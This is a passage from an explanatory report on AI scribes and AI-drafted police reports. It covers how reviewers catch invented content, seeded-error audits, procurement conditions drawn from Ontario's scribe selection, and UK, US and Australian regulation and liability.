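| The transcript primes the listener | People who read a noisy passage before hearing it miss more errors than people who hear it first |

The explanations don't exclude each other, so more than one of these results could occur. Testing rarity would need much longer transcripts, and testing priming would need a group that hears each passage before reading it. For the main comparison, about 390 people per description would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40% in the share who open the recording.

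## Designing a human check that catches invented content

There is little evidence on how many of an AI scribe's errors clinicians catch before they sign a note. The closest figure comes from an experiment, cited by Fox and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. An organization that relies on human review therefore has to design the check carefully and measure how well it works.

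### Keep the source until the check is finished

Invented content is usually plausible, so a reviewer needs the recording or page image to catch it reliably. But privacy rules often favor deleting these sources. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, describes automatic deletion of recordings as preferable where appropriate. In a study it cites, 81.6% of patients consented to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a longer one that covered data storage and corporate involvement. Some patients may refuse if they learn that the clinic keeps recordings.

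One compromise is to delete the recording a fixed time after someone signs the note, rather than a fixed time after the consultation. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) found that doctors signed half of their dictated notes within about a day of getting them back, but the average delay was four and a half days and the longest was 146 days. Deleting audio after a week would have destroyed the recordings behind some of these notes before anyone approved them. The organization can also keep a small random sample longer for audits, with the patients' consent and restricted access.

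The unedited draft is worth keeping too. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an option to keep the original draft in Draft One, its police report software. The option was planned for December 2025 and is off by default. Storing a recording also doesn't guarantee access to it. According to the guide, people in a newly created user role can by default read transcripts but can't play the recordings, even if they have permission to draft reports.

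### Direct attention to the costliest errors

Reviewers seldom have time to compare every word, so they need a short list of what to check first. In the scribe census, most of the serious findings concerned allergies and medicines, examinations, the patient's identity, or the doctor's spoken diagnosis. Fox and colleagues also tell clinicians to look for plans recorded as already carried out. Two groups of such errors contained 46 findings, 44 of which were critical under a written clinical rubric.

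Most of the examples in this table come from the dictated notes that Zhou and colleagues studied.

| What to check | Question to answer from the source | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and doses | Did someone state this drug, dose and timing? | Oxycodone "as needed" became oxycodone every four hours |
| Allergies | Did anyone establish this allergy, or its absence? | A list of four allergies shrank to one |
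| Negations | Does the source give the same yes or no? | "Inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" became "adequate" |
| Numbers | Is it the same number, with the same unit? | A 17-year-old became a 70-year-old |
| Names | Does the source establish this name? | A surgeon's name became "Stathis stairs" |
| Examinations | Could this consultation have included one? | Examination findings in the note of a telephone call |
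| Plans | Did it happen, or did someone only propose it? | A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions |

A professional transcriptionist and the doctor who signed the note both missed the oxycodone error, which reads like an ordinary prescription. Reviewers already notice odd sentences, so the list should direct them to ordinary ones. Fox and colleagues point out that even an invented calendar date can look like a sign of diligence.

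The same approach works for other tools. The reviewer can start with names, totals and reference numbers on a scanned page, and with decisions and who made them in a meeting summary. To find omissions, the reviewer still needs a list of facts drawn from the source.

### Measure reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error placed in an output on purpose to measure how often reviewers catch it. In a crude version, police agencies can have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one in which a convicted criminal has to walk the plank in a community pool, and officers must remove them before submitting the report. This may show that someone read the draft, but not that anyone compared it with the recording, because the errors are obvious without it. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive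 as saying that most agencies didn't want the feature. EFF reports that a bug also let officers bypass the safeguards against unread reports on at least three occasions.

A more useful seeded error reads normally and contradicts the source. It takes some care to make one:

1. Choose errors of the kinds the tool really makes, such as a changed dose, an invented examination, a lost "not" or a missing allergy. Grade their severity in advance.
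2. Take a draft that someone has already checked against the source, and put one error into a copy of it.
3. Search the rest of the document for the same fact. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues used for their omission study, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.
4. Have a second person confirm that the source contradicts the altered text and that it still reads naturally. Discard the copies that fail.
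5. Mix the seeded documents with unaltered ones, and have reviewers check them in their usual software at their usual pace. They should know that such tests take place, but not which documents are involved.
6. Count the errors they corrected and the correct statements they changed by mistake.

The fourth step matters because removing a fact completely from a note is difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried, 44% of the attempts failed their check, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

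Some seeded errors should go into the transcript before the scribe writes its note. Seeding a wrong word or speaker there shows whether reviewers go back to the audio or only compare the note with the transcript. Ekstrom proposes auditing scribes in stages, starting with recognition and speaker labels and then looking for omissions.

#### Removing the errors afterwards

An error seeded to test reviewers could harm a patient if it is left in the record, so the safest test uses acted consultations in a system with no connection to real records. If the test has to use live notes, the software should store the seeded copy separately. At signing, before anything reaches a pharmacy, another clinic or the patient, it should restore the correct text and keep the reviewer's own corrections. A named person should then search the records for every seeded phrase.

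Errors that remain in a record can spread. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added unsupported possible diagnoses to old hospital records, and language models repeated some of them in later summaries. Standard quality measures didn't detect the problem. The additions were artificial, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, but it is a good reason not to leave test errors in records.

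#### How many errors to seed

To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

seeded errors. The number is largest when p is 50%, so that is the safe value to assume in advance. For a margin of ten percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. A margin of five points takes 384 errors, and a test with only 20 has a margin of about 22 points.

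These numbers are for one overall rate, and separate rates for wrong doses and for omissions would take about 96 errors of each kind. The errors should also be spread over many reviewers, because a test with only three mainly measures how well those three catch errors. If one note in 20 contains a seeded error, a test with 96 errors needs 1,920 notes. Seeding more of the notes would be faster, but frequent errors may make reviewers more alert than usual.

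### How many flawed notes get through

Suppose a scribe writes 1,000 notes and 31.3% have at least one error, the rate found in the census. If reviewers fully correct half of the 313 flawed drafts, about 156 flawed notes still enter the record. The last column repeats the calculation for potentially serious errors, which physicians noticed in 5.3% of drafts in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues.

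| Flawed drafts that reviewers fully correct | Flawed notes entering the record, out of 313 | Notes with a serious error, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 235 | 40 |
| 33% | 210 | 36 |
| 50% | 156 | 26 |
| 75% | 78 | 13 |
| 90% | 31 | 5 |
| 95% | 16 | 3 |

A seeded test with one error per note measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, which is usually higher than the share of flawed notes they fully correct. Flawed notes in the census averaged about 1.5 distinct errors each. If reviewers catch half of all errors, and each catch is independent, they have only a 25% chance of catching both errors in a note that has two.

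### A separate trained reviewer

A separate reviewer has the most encouraging results of the available aids. Zhou and colleagues followed 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software produced a first draft of each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
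|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists accounted for nearly 90% of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%, before the doctors saw the notes. The doctors then roughly halved the number of remaining errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite the whole fall in a passage about clinicians' review of drafts.

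The study had no group of notes that only doctors corrected, so it can't show how well doctors would have done alone. The researchers also consulted the transcriptionists' versions when preparing the correct texts, which may have hidden some of the transcriptionists' mistakes. The doctors were dictating finished notes, so the software mostly misheard or dropped words. A transcriptionist who is good at finding those errors might be worse at catching a fluent description of an examination that never happened in a summary of a conversation.

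Even trained reviewers miss many errors. The study's two annotators marked 329 errors in a sample of 33 notes, but only 171 were marked by both. Most of the rest were minor wording changes, though 32 involved clinical information. Two independent reviewers are therefore better than one for the most important documents.

### Aids for people who can't read the translation

A doctor who hands over translated instructions often can't read them. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two aids for judging translations with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from emergency department instructions, each with a Chinese version by Google Translate, and decided whether they would give the translation to a patient. They first did this without help. Then 30 got a rating from an automatic quality model,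 and 35 got the Chinese text machine-translated back into English (a back-translation).

The main score combined accuracy with confidence. A right answer earned up to 100 points and a wrong one lost up to 100, depending on how sure the physician was. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality rating, but hardly changed with back-translation (7.9 to 8.6). For dangerous mistranslations, however, back-translation worked much better:

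| Instruction | Risk from the mistranslation | Correctly withheld, back-translation | Correctly withheld, quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| You probably fainted because of a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
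| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The model rated two of the nine translations with a moderate or greater risk as fully consistent with the original, so its quality ratings did not catch every risky translation. Back-translation can also hide errors, because the second translation can correct a mistake made in the first.

The physicians with quality ratings did better on adequate translations, which explains their higher overall score. Nearly half of the sentences in the experiment were mistranslated. In ordinary use, most sentences are adequate, so needless rejections would be more common than in the experiment. For medical instructions, those extra rejections are usually acceptable. A clinic could show both aids and send any sentence that either one casts doubt on to a human translator, although the study didn't test the combination. It also tested only one language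 pair, with a 2023 translation system.

### Second systems, source links and uncertainty marks

A second system is most useful if it makes different errors from the first. For a transcript, this could be a recognizer that processes the audio frame by frame, since such recognizers seldom invent fluent text. The software would highlight passages where the main tool wrote a sentence and the second one found no words, and a person would listen to the audio for those passages.

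For a clinical note, the second system can be a language model that compares the note with the transcript. In the omission study, such models were good at detecting added or altered facts. Omissions were much harder to find, but with a prompt that listed the facts first, a model caught 58.9% of those rated critical. Fox and colleagues also tested their best ordinary judge on 300 clinical texts without any source to compare them with. Physicians had labeled an error in about half of the texts. The judge found 51.3% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

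By contrast, the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. One sensible approach is therefore to have the model search for additions while the person concentrates on omissions. But these studies measured what models detect, not whether people correct more notes when they see the flags. A test could measure this by planting errors in notes and comparing how many reviewers correct with and without flags.

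There is less evidence for linking each sentence to its source. The pilot study of linked record summaries suggests that links save time, but not that they help people catch more inventions. A link should play the recording, because a link to the transcript can't reveal a misheard word. Reviewers also have to check what follows the linked passage. A link from "amoxicillin prescribed" to "I'll send amoxicillin" looks convincing even if the doctor corrects this in the next sentence.

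Marks for uncertain words help only if someone acts on them. Transcriptionists in the dictation study left a visible blank wherever they couldn't understand the recording, and 16 of the 217 signed notes still had such blanks. In three of these, the missing word was clinically significant. Draft One puts bracketed placeholders where information is missing and blocks submission while any remain, but officers can get around this by deleting the placeholders. Automatic marks based on the decoder's probabilities are more likely to reveal mishearings than fluent fabrications.

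### Signatures and access for the person described

A sign-off box, such as the one recommended in Ontario, makes clear who is responsible for a text but provides little evidence that anyone read it. The doctors in the dictation study had signed even the notes with visible blanks. Draft One asks officers to type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, but they can copy up to half of the draft in short pieces before the statement appears.

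Letting people read the records that describe them can catch errors that no reviewer would suspect. Patients know which drugs they take and whether they have diabetes, and some have found false statements that staff missed, but they can't easily judge a technical finding. Organizations should offer this access as an additional check, with a simple way to request corrections, but its catch rate is unknown.

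### Why editing is a poor measure of checking

Software can easily count how many words a reviewer changed, but the count doesn't reliably show how carefully they checked the draft. A reviewer may change nothing because the draft was good or because they didn't read it. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave the top quality score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes. Family doctors changed 8.3%, although some of their drafts scored much lower.

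Many edits to AI drafts do not correct errors. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Of these passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medicines. Some edits corrected the draft, as when "Keppra one pump" became "Keppra 500 mg". Others added detail, as when "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy". The researchers compared drafts with final notes rather than with recordings, so they could not identify errors that clinicians missed.

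Requiring a minimum amount of editing can make the count even less informative. Draft One lets agencies require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, and moved or deleted words count as changed. An officer could apparently meet the 10% requirement in a 400-word report by moving a 40-word paragraph. An officer who carefully checked an accurate draft would still have to change it.

Editing figures can still help reveal a problem. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians leave unedited or edit heavily. If the unedited share rises from 15% to 40% within a few months, the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. A seeded test can distinguish between these two explanations.

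### When review can't work

Before relying on review, the organization should decide how many flawed documents it can tolerate. If a share f of the drafts is flawed and it can accept a share a in the record, reviewers have to fully correct at least

1 − a / f

of the flawed drafts. With 313 flawed notes per 1,000 and a limit of 10, this is 97%. The professional transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, in what was probably an easier task. If reviewers correct only half of the flawed drafts, the tool can meet the same limit only if no more than 2% of its drafts are flawed.

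Review can also take too long to be practical. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or 90 minutes for 20 patients. The time savings reported for scribes account only for the checking clinicians did, so a more thorough check could eliminate those savings.

The tool should not be used for a task if any of these conditions applies and the organization can't change it:

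- the source is gone, or the reviewer can't open it
- nobody available understands the source well enough to check the output, and an error could cause serious harm
- people act on the output before anyone can check it
- a proper check takes as long as doing the work without the tool
- seeded tests show that too many serious errors get through

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have decided not to accept police narratives written with AI assistance, according to EFF. A narrower use of AI may still be possible. Stanley, who opposes AI-drafted police reports, suggests that officers could record a spoken account of what they remember, have a computer transcribe it, and keep the audio with the report. The transcript could still include invented words, but the officer would know what it should contain, and anyone who doubted a sentence could check it against the recording.

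## Setting conditions for purchase, use and regulation

Before signing a contract, a buyer has its best chance of securing the recordings, drafts and test results that these checks require. Ontario's selection of AI scribes shows which conditions matter. The province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors from which doctors, therapists and other health professionals can buy scribes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, criticizes how the agency chose the vendors.

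### What the Ontario test found

Vendors first had to declare that their products met a list of requirements, including comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then sent each of them the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals from two provincial health bodies checked the resulting notes. All 20 approved scribes made errors:

| Problem | Scribes, out of 20 |
|---|---|
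| Fabricated content | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed such details in both notes | 6 |

The fabrications included blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody had mentioned, and statements such as "no masses found", which a later reader would take as the result of an examination.

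Errors were widespread, but these numbers aren't failure rates for ordinary consultations. Every scribe processed the same two conversations, so one hard-to-recognize drug name could account for all 12 wrong drugs. The purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, and the products have probably changed since the test.

### Why inaccurate products passed

Vendors needed 371 of 530 points for approval. Accuracy was worth 20 points, about an eighth as much as having a presence in Ontario.

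| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security, including audit reports and risk assessments | 93 | 55 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, such as price and training | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
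| Total | 530 | 405 |

No criterion in this stage had a minimum score, so a vendor with full marks elsewhere could score zero on accuracy, security and bias and still reach 407 points. The average approved vendor would have passed with no points for accuracy, since 405 − 12 is 393.

The auditors recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and setting a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario refused to increase the weights but agreed to set minimum scores. For accuracy, the minimum matters more than the weight, because a vendor could lose 159 points and still pass. Without a minimum, a zero for accuracy would guarantee rejection only if accuracy were worth more than 159 points. However, Supply Ontario described the new minimums as a way to emphasize security and privacy, and its reply doesn't mention accuracy.

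### From gaps to purchase conditions

The vendors produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. If a scribe fabricates something in half of its attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five attempts will contain no fabrication. The auditors don't report that any vendor did this, but the buyer had no way to rule it out.

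They recommended mandatory live demonstrations. Supply Ontario agreed with the recommendation but promised only to "consider" demonstrations. A national Canadian program has already used them to choose AI scribes, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). However, a demonstration covers only a few consultations, so it is better for the buyer to run the test itself.

Doctors in Ontario had guidelines telling them to review each note, but the software was not required to make them confirm they had. The auditors recommended requiring this confirmation, and Supply Ontario will study whether this is feasible.

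These gaps suggest the following conditions, which also work for other conversion tools if the buyer replaces the recordings with documents or scanned pages:

| Gap in Ontario | Condition for a purchase |
|---|---|
| Vendors declared that their own products met the requirements | The vendor discloses its test method and results, and the buyer repeats part of the test |
| Accuracy had no minimum score | The product fails if it exceeds a set rate of fabrications, with a stricter limit for serious ones |
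| Vendors produced the notes offline | The buyer runs recordings that the vendor has never heard through the product on sale, several times, and keeps every output |
| The test used two recordings | The buyer chooses the number of recordings according to the failure rate it needs to rule out |
| Doctors did not have to confirm their review | The product keeps the recording until someone signs the note, and the buyer measures how many errors reviewers catch |

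Buyers should set the limits before seeing any results. Otherwise they will be tempted to accept whatever the cheapest or most popular product achieves.

### Rights to keep after the purchase

A test describes one version of a product, and an update can change the results for better or worse. In a July 2026 letter to hospitals, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the health service asks for contracts that let the buyer monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. In practice, a buyer could ask for:

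- written notice before any change to the model, its instructions or the filters around it
- time to repeat the original test on the new version
- the right to stay on the old version, or leave without a penalty, if the new one fails
- access to recordings, transcripts and unedited drafts for audits
- permission to publish test results with examples
- a deadline for the vendor to report serious errors that other customers find

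The fifth right matters because terms of service prevented Fox and colleagues from publishing the text of the notes in their scribe census. Without permission to publish such text, each buyer has to find the same errors again.

Buyers should also find out how a product processes audio before transcribing it. The BMJ's *AI scribes* reports experts' concern about lossy compression, which makes audio files smaller by discarding sound the software treats as unimportant. If the product keeps only the compressed file, a reviewer may be unable to hear a word that was clear in the room.

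The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* recommends that hospitals collect and analyze their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer. It also limits pilots to four months and holds them to the normal requirements. Exempting pilots would leave a loophole, because a free trial can put false statements into real records just as a paid product can.

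Some conditions apply to staff rather than vendors. NHS England's letter calls for training on the tools' limitations and a clear way to report incidents. An organization should also list the permitted tasks and switch off features it has not tested, because a scribe that passed a test on clinic notes may do much worse at drafting discharge letters from a long patient record.

### How the UK changed its position

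Accounts of UK regulation seem to contradict each other because the rules changed in July 2026.

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | NHS England publishes guidance under which a scribe is a medical device if it produces summaries for a medical purpose |
| June 2025 | NHS England tells health organizations that any scribe that summarizes needs at least Class I device status |
| July 2026 | The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says that transcribing and summarizing alone don't make a scribe a medical device |
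| August 2026 | The Next Web reports that 27 scribes are in use in England and that the MHRA has not classified them as devices |

The first row is based on a summary in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, by Sinclair McAusland of the law firm Burges Salmon. The second row comes from SSLMCs, which advises GP practices. The Ontario auditors pointed to the 2025 rule as an example in May 2026, about eleven weeks before the MHRA published its guidance.

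The August report in The Next Web describes how the regulator treats scribes as a category, so individual products may still be registered as devices. The vendor T-Pro (2025) said in June 2025 that it was registering its scribe as Class I.

The change also had a limited effect on testing. Class I is the lowest risk level, and manufacturers certify these products themselves, as Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* explains, so registration never meant that an outside body had measured how often a scribe invents content. But device manufacturers must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, and those duties don't apply to a scribe that isn't a device.

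England has some national oversight of these tools, although The Next Web says it has none. National clinical safety standards require suppliers to assess the risks of any digital health product, and hospitals to do the same before using it. NHS England also keeps a register of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete.

### Intended purpose and invented advice

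The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) bases the classification on a product's intended purpose, which depends on what its maker claims in instructions, labels and advertising. The guidance gives nine examples, including these:

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a letter from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
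| Suggests billing or record codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Only summarizes, but its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Offers optional "insights" with possible diagnoses, plus a disclaimer | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

The first and fourth products can be identical software. The difference is the advertising, so vendors have a reason to describe their scribes modestly.

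Under the rule, a scribe designed to recommend blood tests is a device, but one that invents such a recommendation by mistake doesn't become a device, because unintended output does not in itself create a new purpose. Scribes in the Ontario test did invent recommendations of this kind. The rule classifies products by what they are meant to do, so a buyer can't use the classification to judge how often they invent content.

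The MHRA lists hallucination as a known hazard and expects manufacturers to reduce it through design before they resort to warnings. However, its guidance doesn't cover how to manage products that aren't medical devices, such as ordinary scribes.

### The United States and other countries

US law leads to a similar result. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from that definition. They include software for administrative support and software that serves as an electronic patient record, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

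The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) concludes that a tool that only transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight, though diagnostic features could change this. Even then, US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An AI scribe that also makes recommendations could therefore be a medical device in Britain but not in the United States.

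The Cures Act also exempts software for "converting formats", but this exemption covers only certain test results and device data, not conversations.

The FDA still has to publish a report every two years on the risks and benefits of the exempted software. In July 2026, it requested evidence for the next report, including evidence on whether users rely too much on such tools (Bass, Berry & Sims (2026)). Hospitals with audit results could submit them for later reports, which would give the FDA error rates for products it doesn't otherwise examine.

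Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), applies a similar test, under which a scribe is a device if it makes clinical recommendations. The TGA also reviewed scribes on the market. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that eight of the 12 most widely used scribes had functions that probably make them devices. Two probably weren't devices, and the regulator needed more information about the other two. The review looked at functions, so it doesn't show how accurate the notes were.

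The Australian result is a reason to be careful about generalizing across the British products. Any of the 27 scribes that suggests diagnoses or treatments would be a device under the MHRA's rule, whatever its vendor calls it. A hospital should ask for a list of all functions, including optional ones, and ask again after each update.

### Who is responsible for an error

Vendors often use warnings to give users part of the responsibility. A buyer of Nabla's Whisper-based tool who read only Nabla's documents could have missed OpenAI's advice against high-risk uses of Whisper. Buyers therefore have reason to ask which models a product contains and what uses the models' makers advise against.

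The MHRA considers warnings the weakest way to reduce a risk, and a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't keep a product from counting as a medical device if its advertising implies otherwise. A warning also changes the error rate only if it leads someone to check more carefully or not to use the tool.

The clinician who uses a scribe is responsible for reviewing and approving its output, according to NHS England's letter. The hospital or practice also has a duty of care to the patient that it can't hand over to a supplier. NHS England explains in its guidance that liability may fall on the organization if nobody can establish who else is liable, or if the supplier doesn't have enough insurance. The organization can then try to recover the money from the supplier.

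The contract affects how much a buyer can recover from the supplier. Suppose a hospital pays £500,000 to a patient harmed because the software invented an allergy, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to £50,000. The hospital may have to bear the other £450,000, even if the supplier was entirely at fault. Buyers should therefore compare the liability limit and the supplier's insurance with the harm an error could cause, not with the price of the software.

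Courts have not settled how to divide responsibility between the three. NHS England describes liability for AI products as largely uncharted, with limited case law. Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed that this uncertainty was a significant obstacle to adoption, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. Healthwatch wants clear rules on who is liable.

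Good records will help however the courts rule. If only the signed note is kept, the clinician's signature may be the only evidence of where a false statement came from.

### Arguments for and against stricter rules

The main argument against stricter classification is that it could delay tools that clinicians find useful. When it announced the commission, the UK government said regulatory uncertainty was holding back AI note-taking (UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*). The industry association techUK welcomed the MHRA's guidance for its clarity (techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation*).

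Demand is high. When the national Canadian program offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year license, more than 10,000 registered within two weeks. About 90% of clinicians in an independent evaluation rated the scribe valuable, and about three-quarters reported saving time. Most participants in the C.D. Howe Institute's discussion thought that investing too little in healthcare AI was riskier than wider adoption, as long as safeguards kept up with it. These are good reasons to make scribes available, but clinicians' ratings don't measure how many errors remain in the notes.

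But the MHRA's decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, the BMJ reports. They object that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. A single practice also can't easily run a test with hundreds of recordings, whereas a regulator or national buyer could run it once for everyone. England's health safety investigator has begun investigating scribes in hospitals, which it calls an example of technology spreading before people fully understand its effects on safety (HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*).

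The benefit of stricter classification depends on the class. Returning scribes to Class I would bring back the duty to report serious incidents at little cost, but manufacturers would still certify their own products. Class IIa, the next level up, requires certification by an outside body. That would give buyers more assurance, but it would probably raise prices and slow updates, including those that fix errors.

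In September 2026, the commission recommended a different approach for AI devices, with limited authorization at first and continuous monitoring afterwards (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). This suits products that change often. But ordinary scribes aren't devices under the July guidance, so the monitoring might not cover them unless the government extends it. The government had not yet responded when the commission published its recommendations.

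A regulator could also require every scribe vendor to report serious errors and publish the results of a common test, whether or not the product is a medical device. Products would not need advance approval, and small clinics could compare error rates without running their own tests. It would be hard to keep the test recordings secret and replace them regularly, but otherwise vendors could tune their products to them.

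People disagree about mandatory sign-off. It ensures that someone takes responsibility for a note before it enters the record, and in Healthwatch's poll, 69% of people said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output. But a clinician with no recording and thirty seconds per note can't keep that commitment, and the signature then mainly determines who gets the blame. An organization that requires sign-off should therefore also have to provide the source and enough time to check the output against it.
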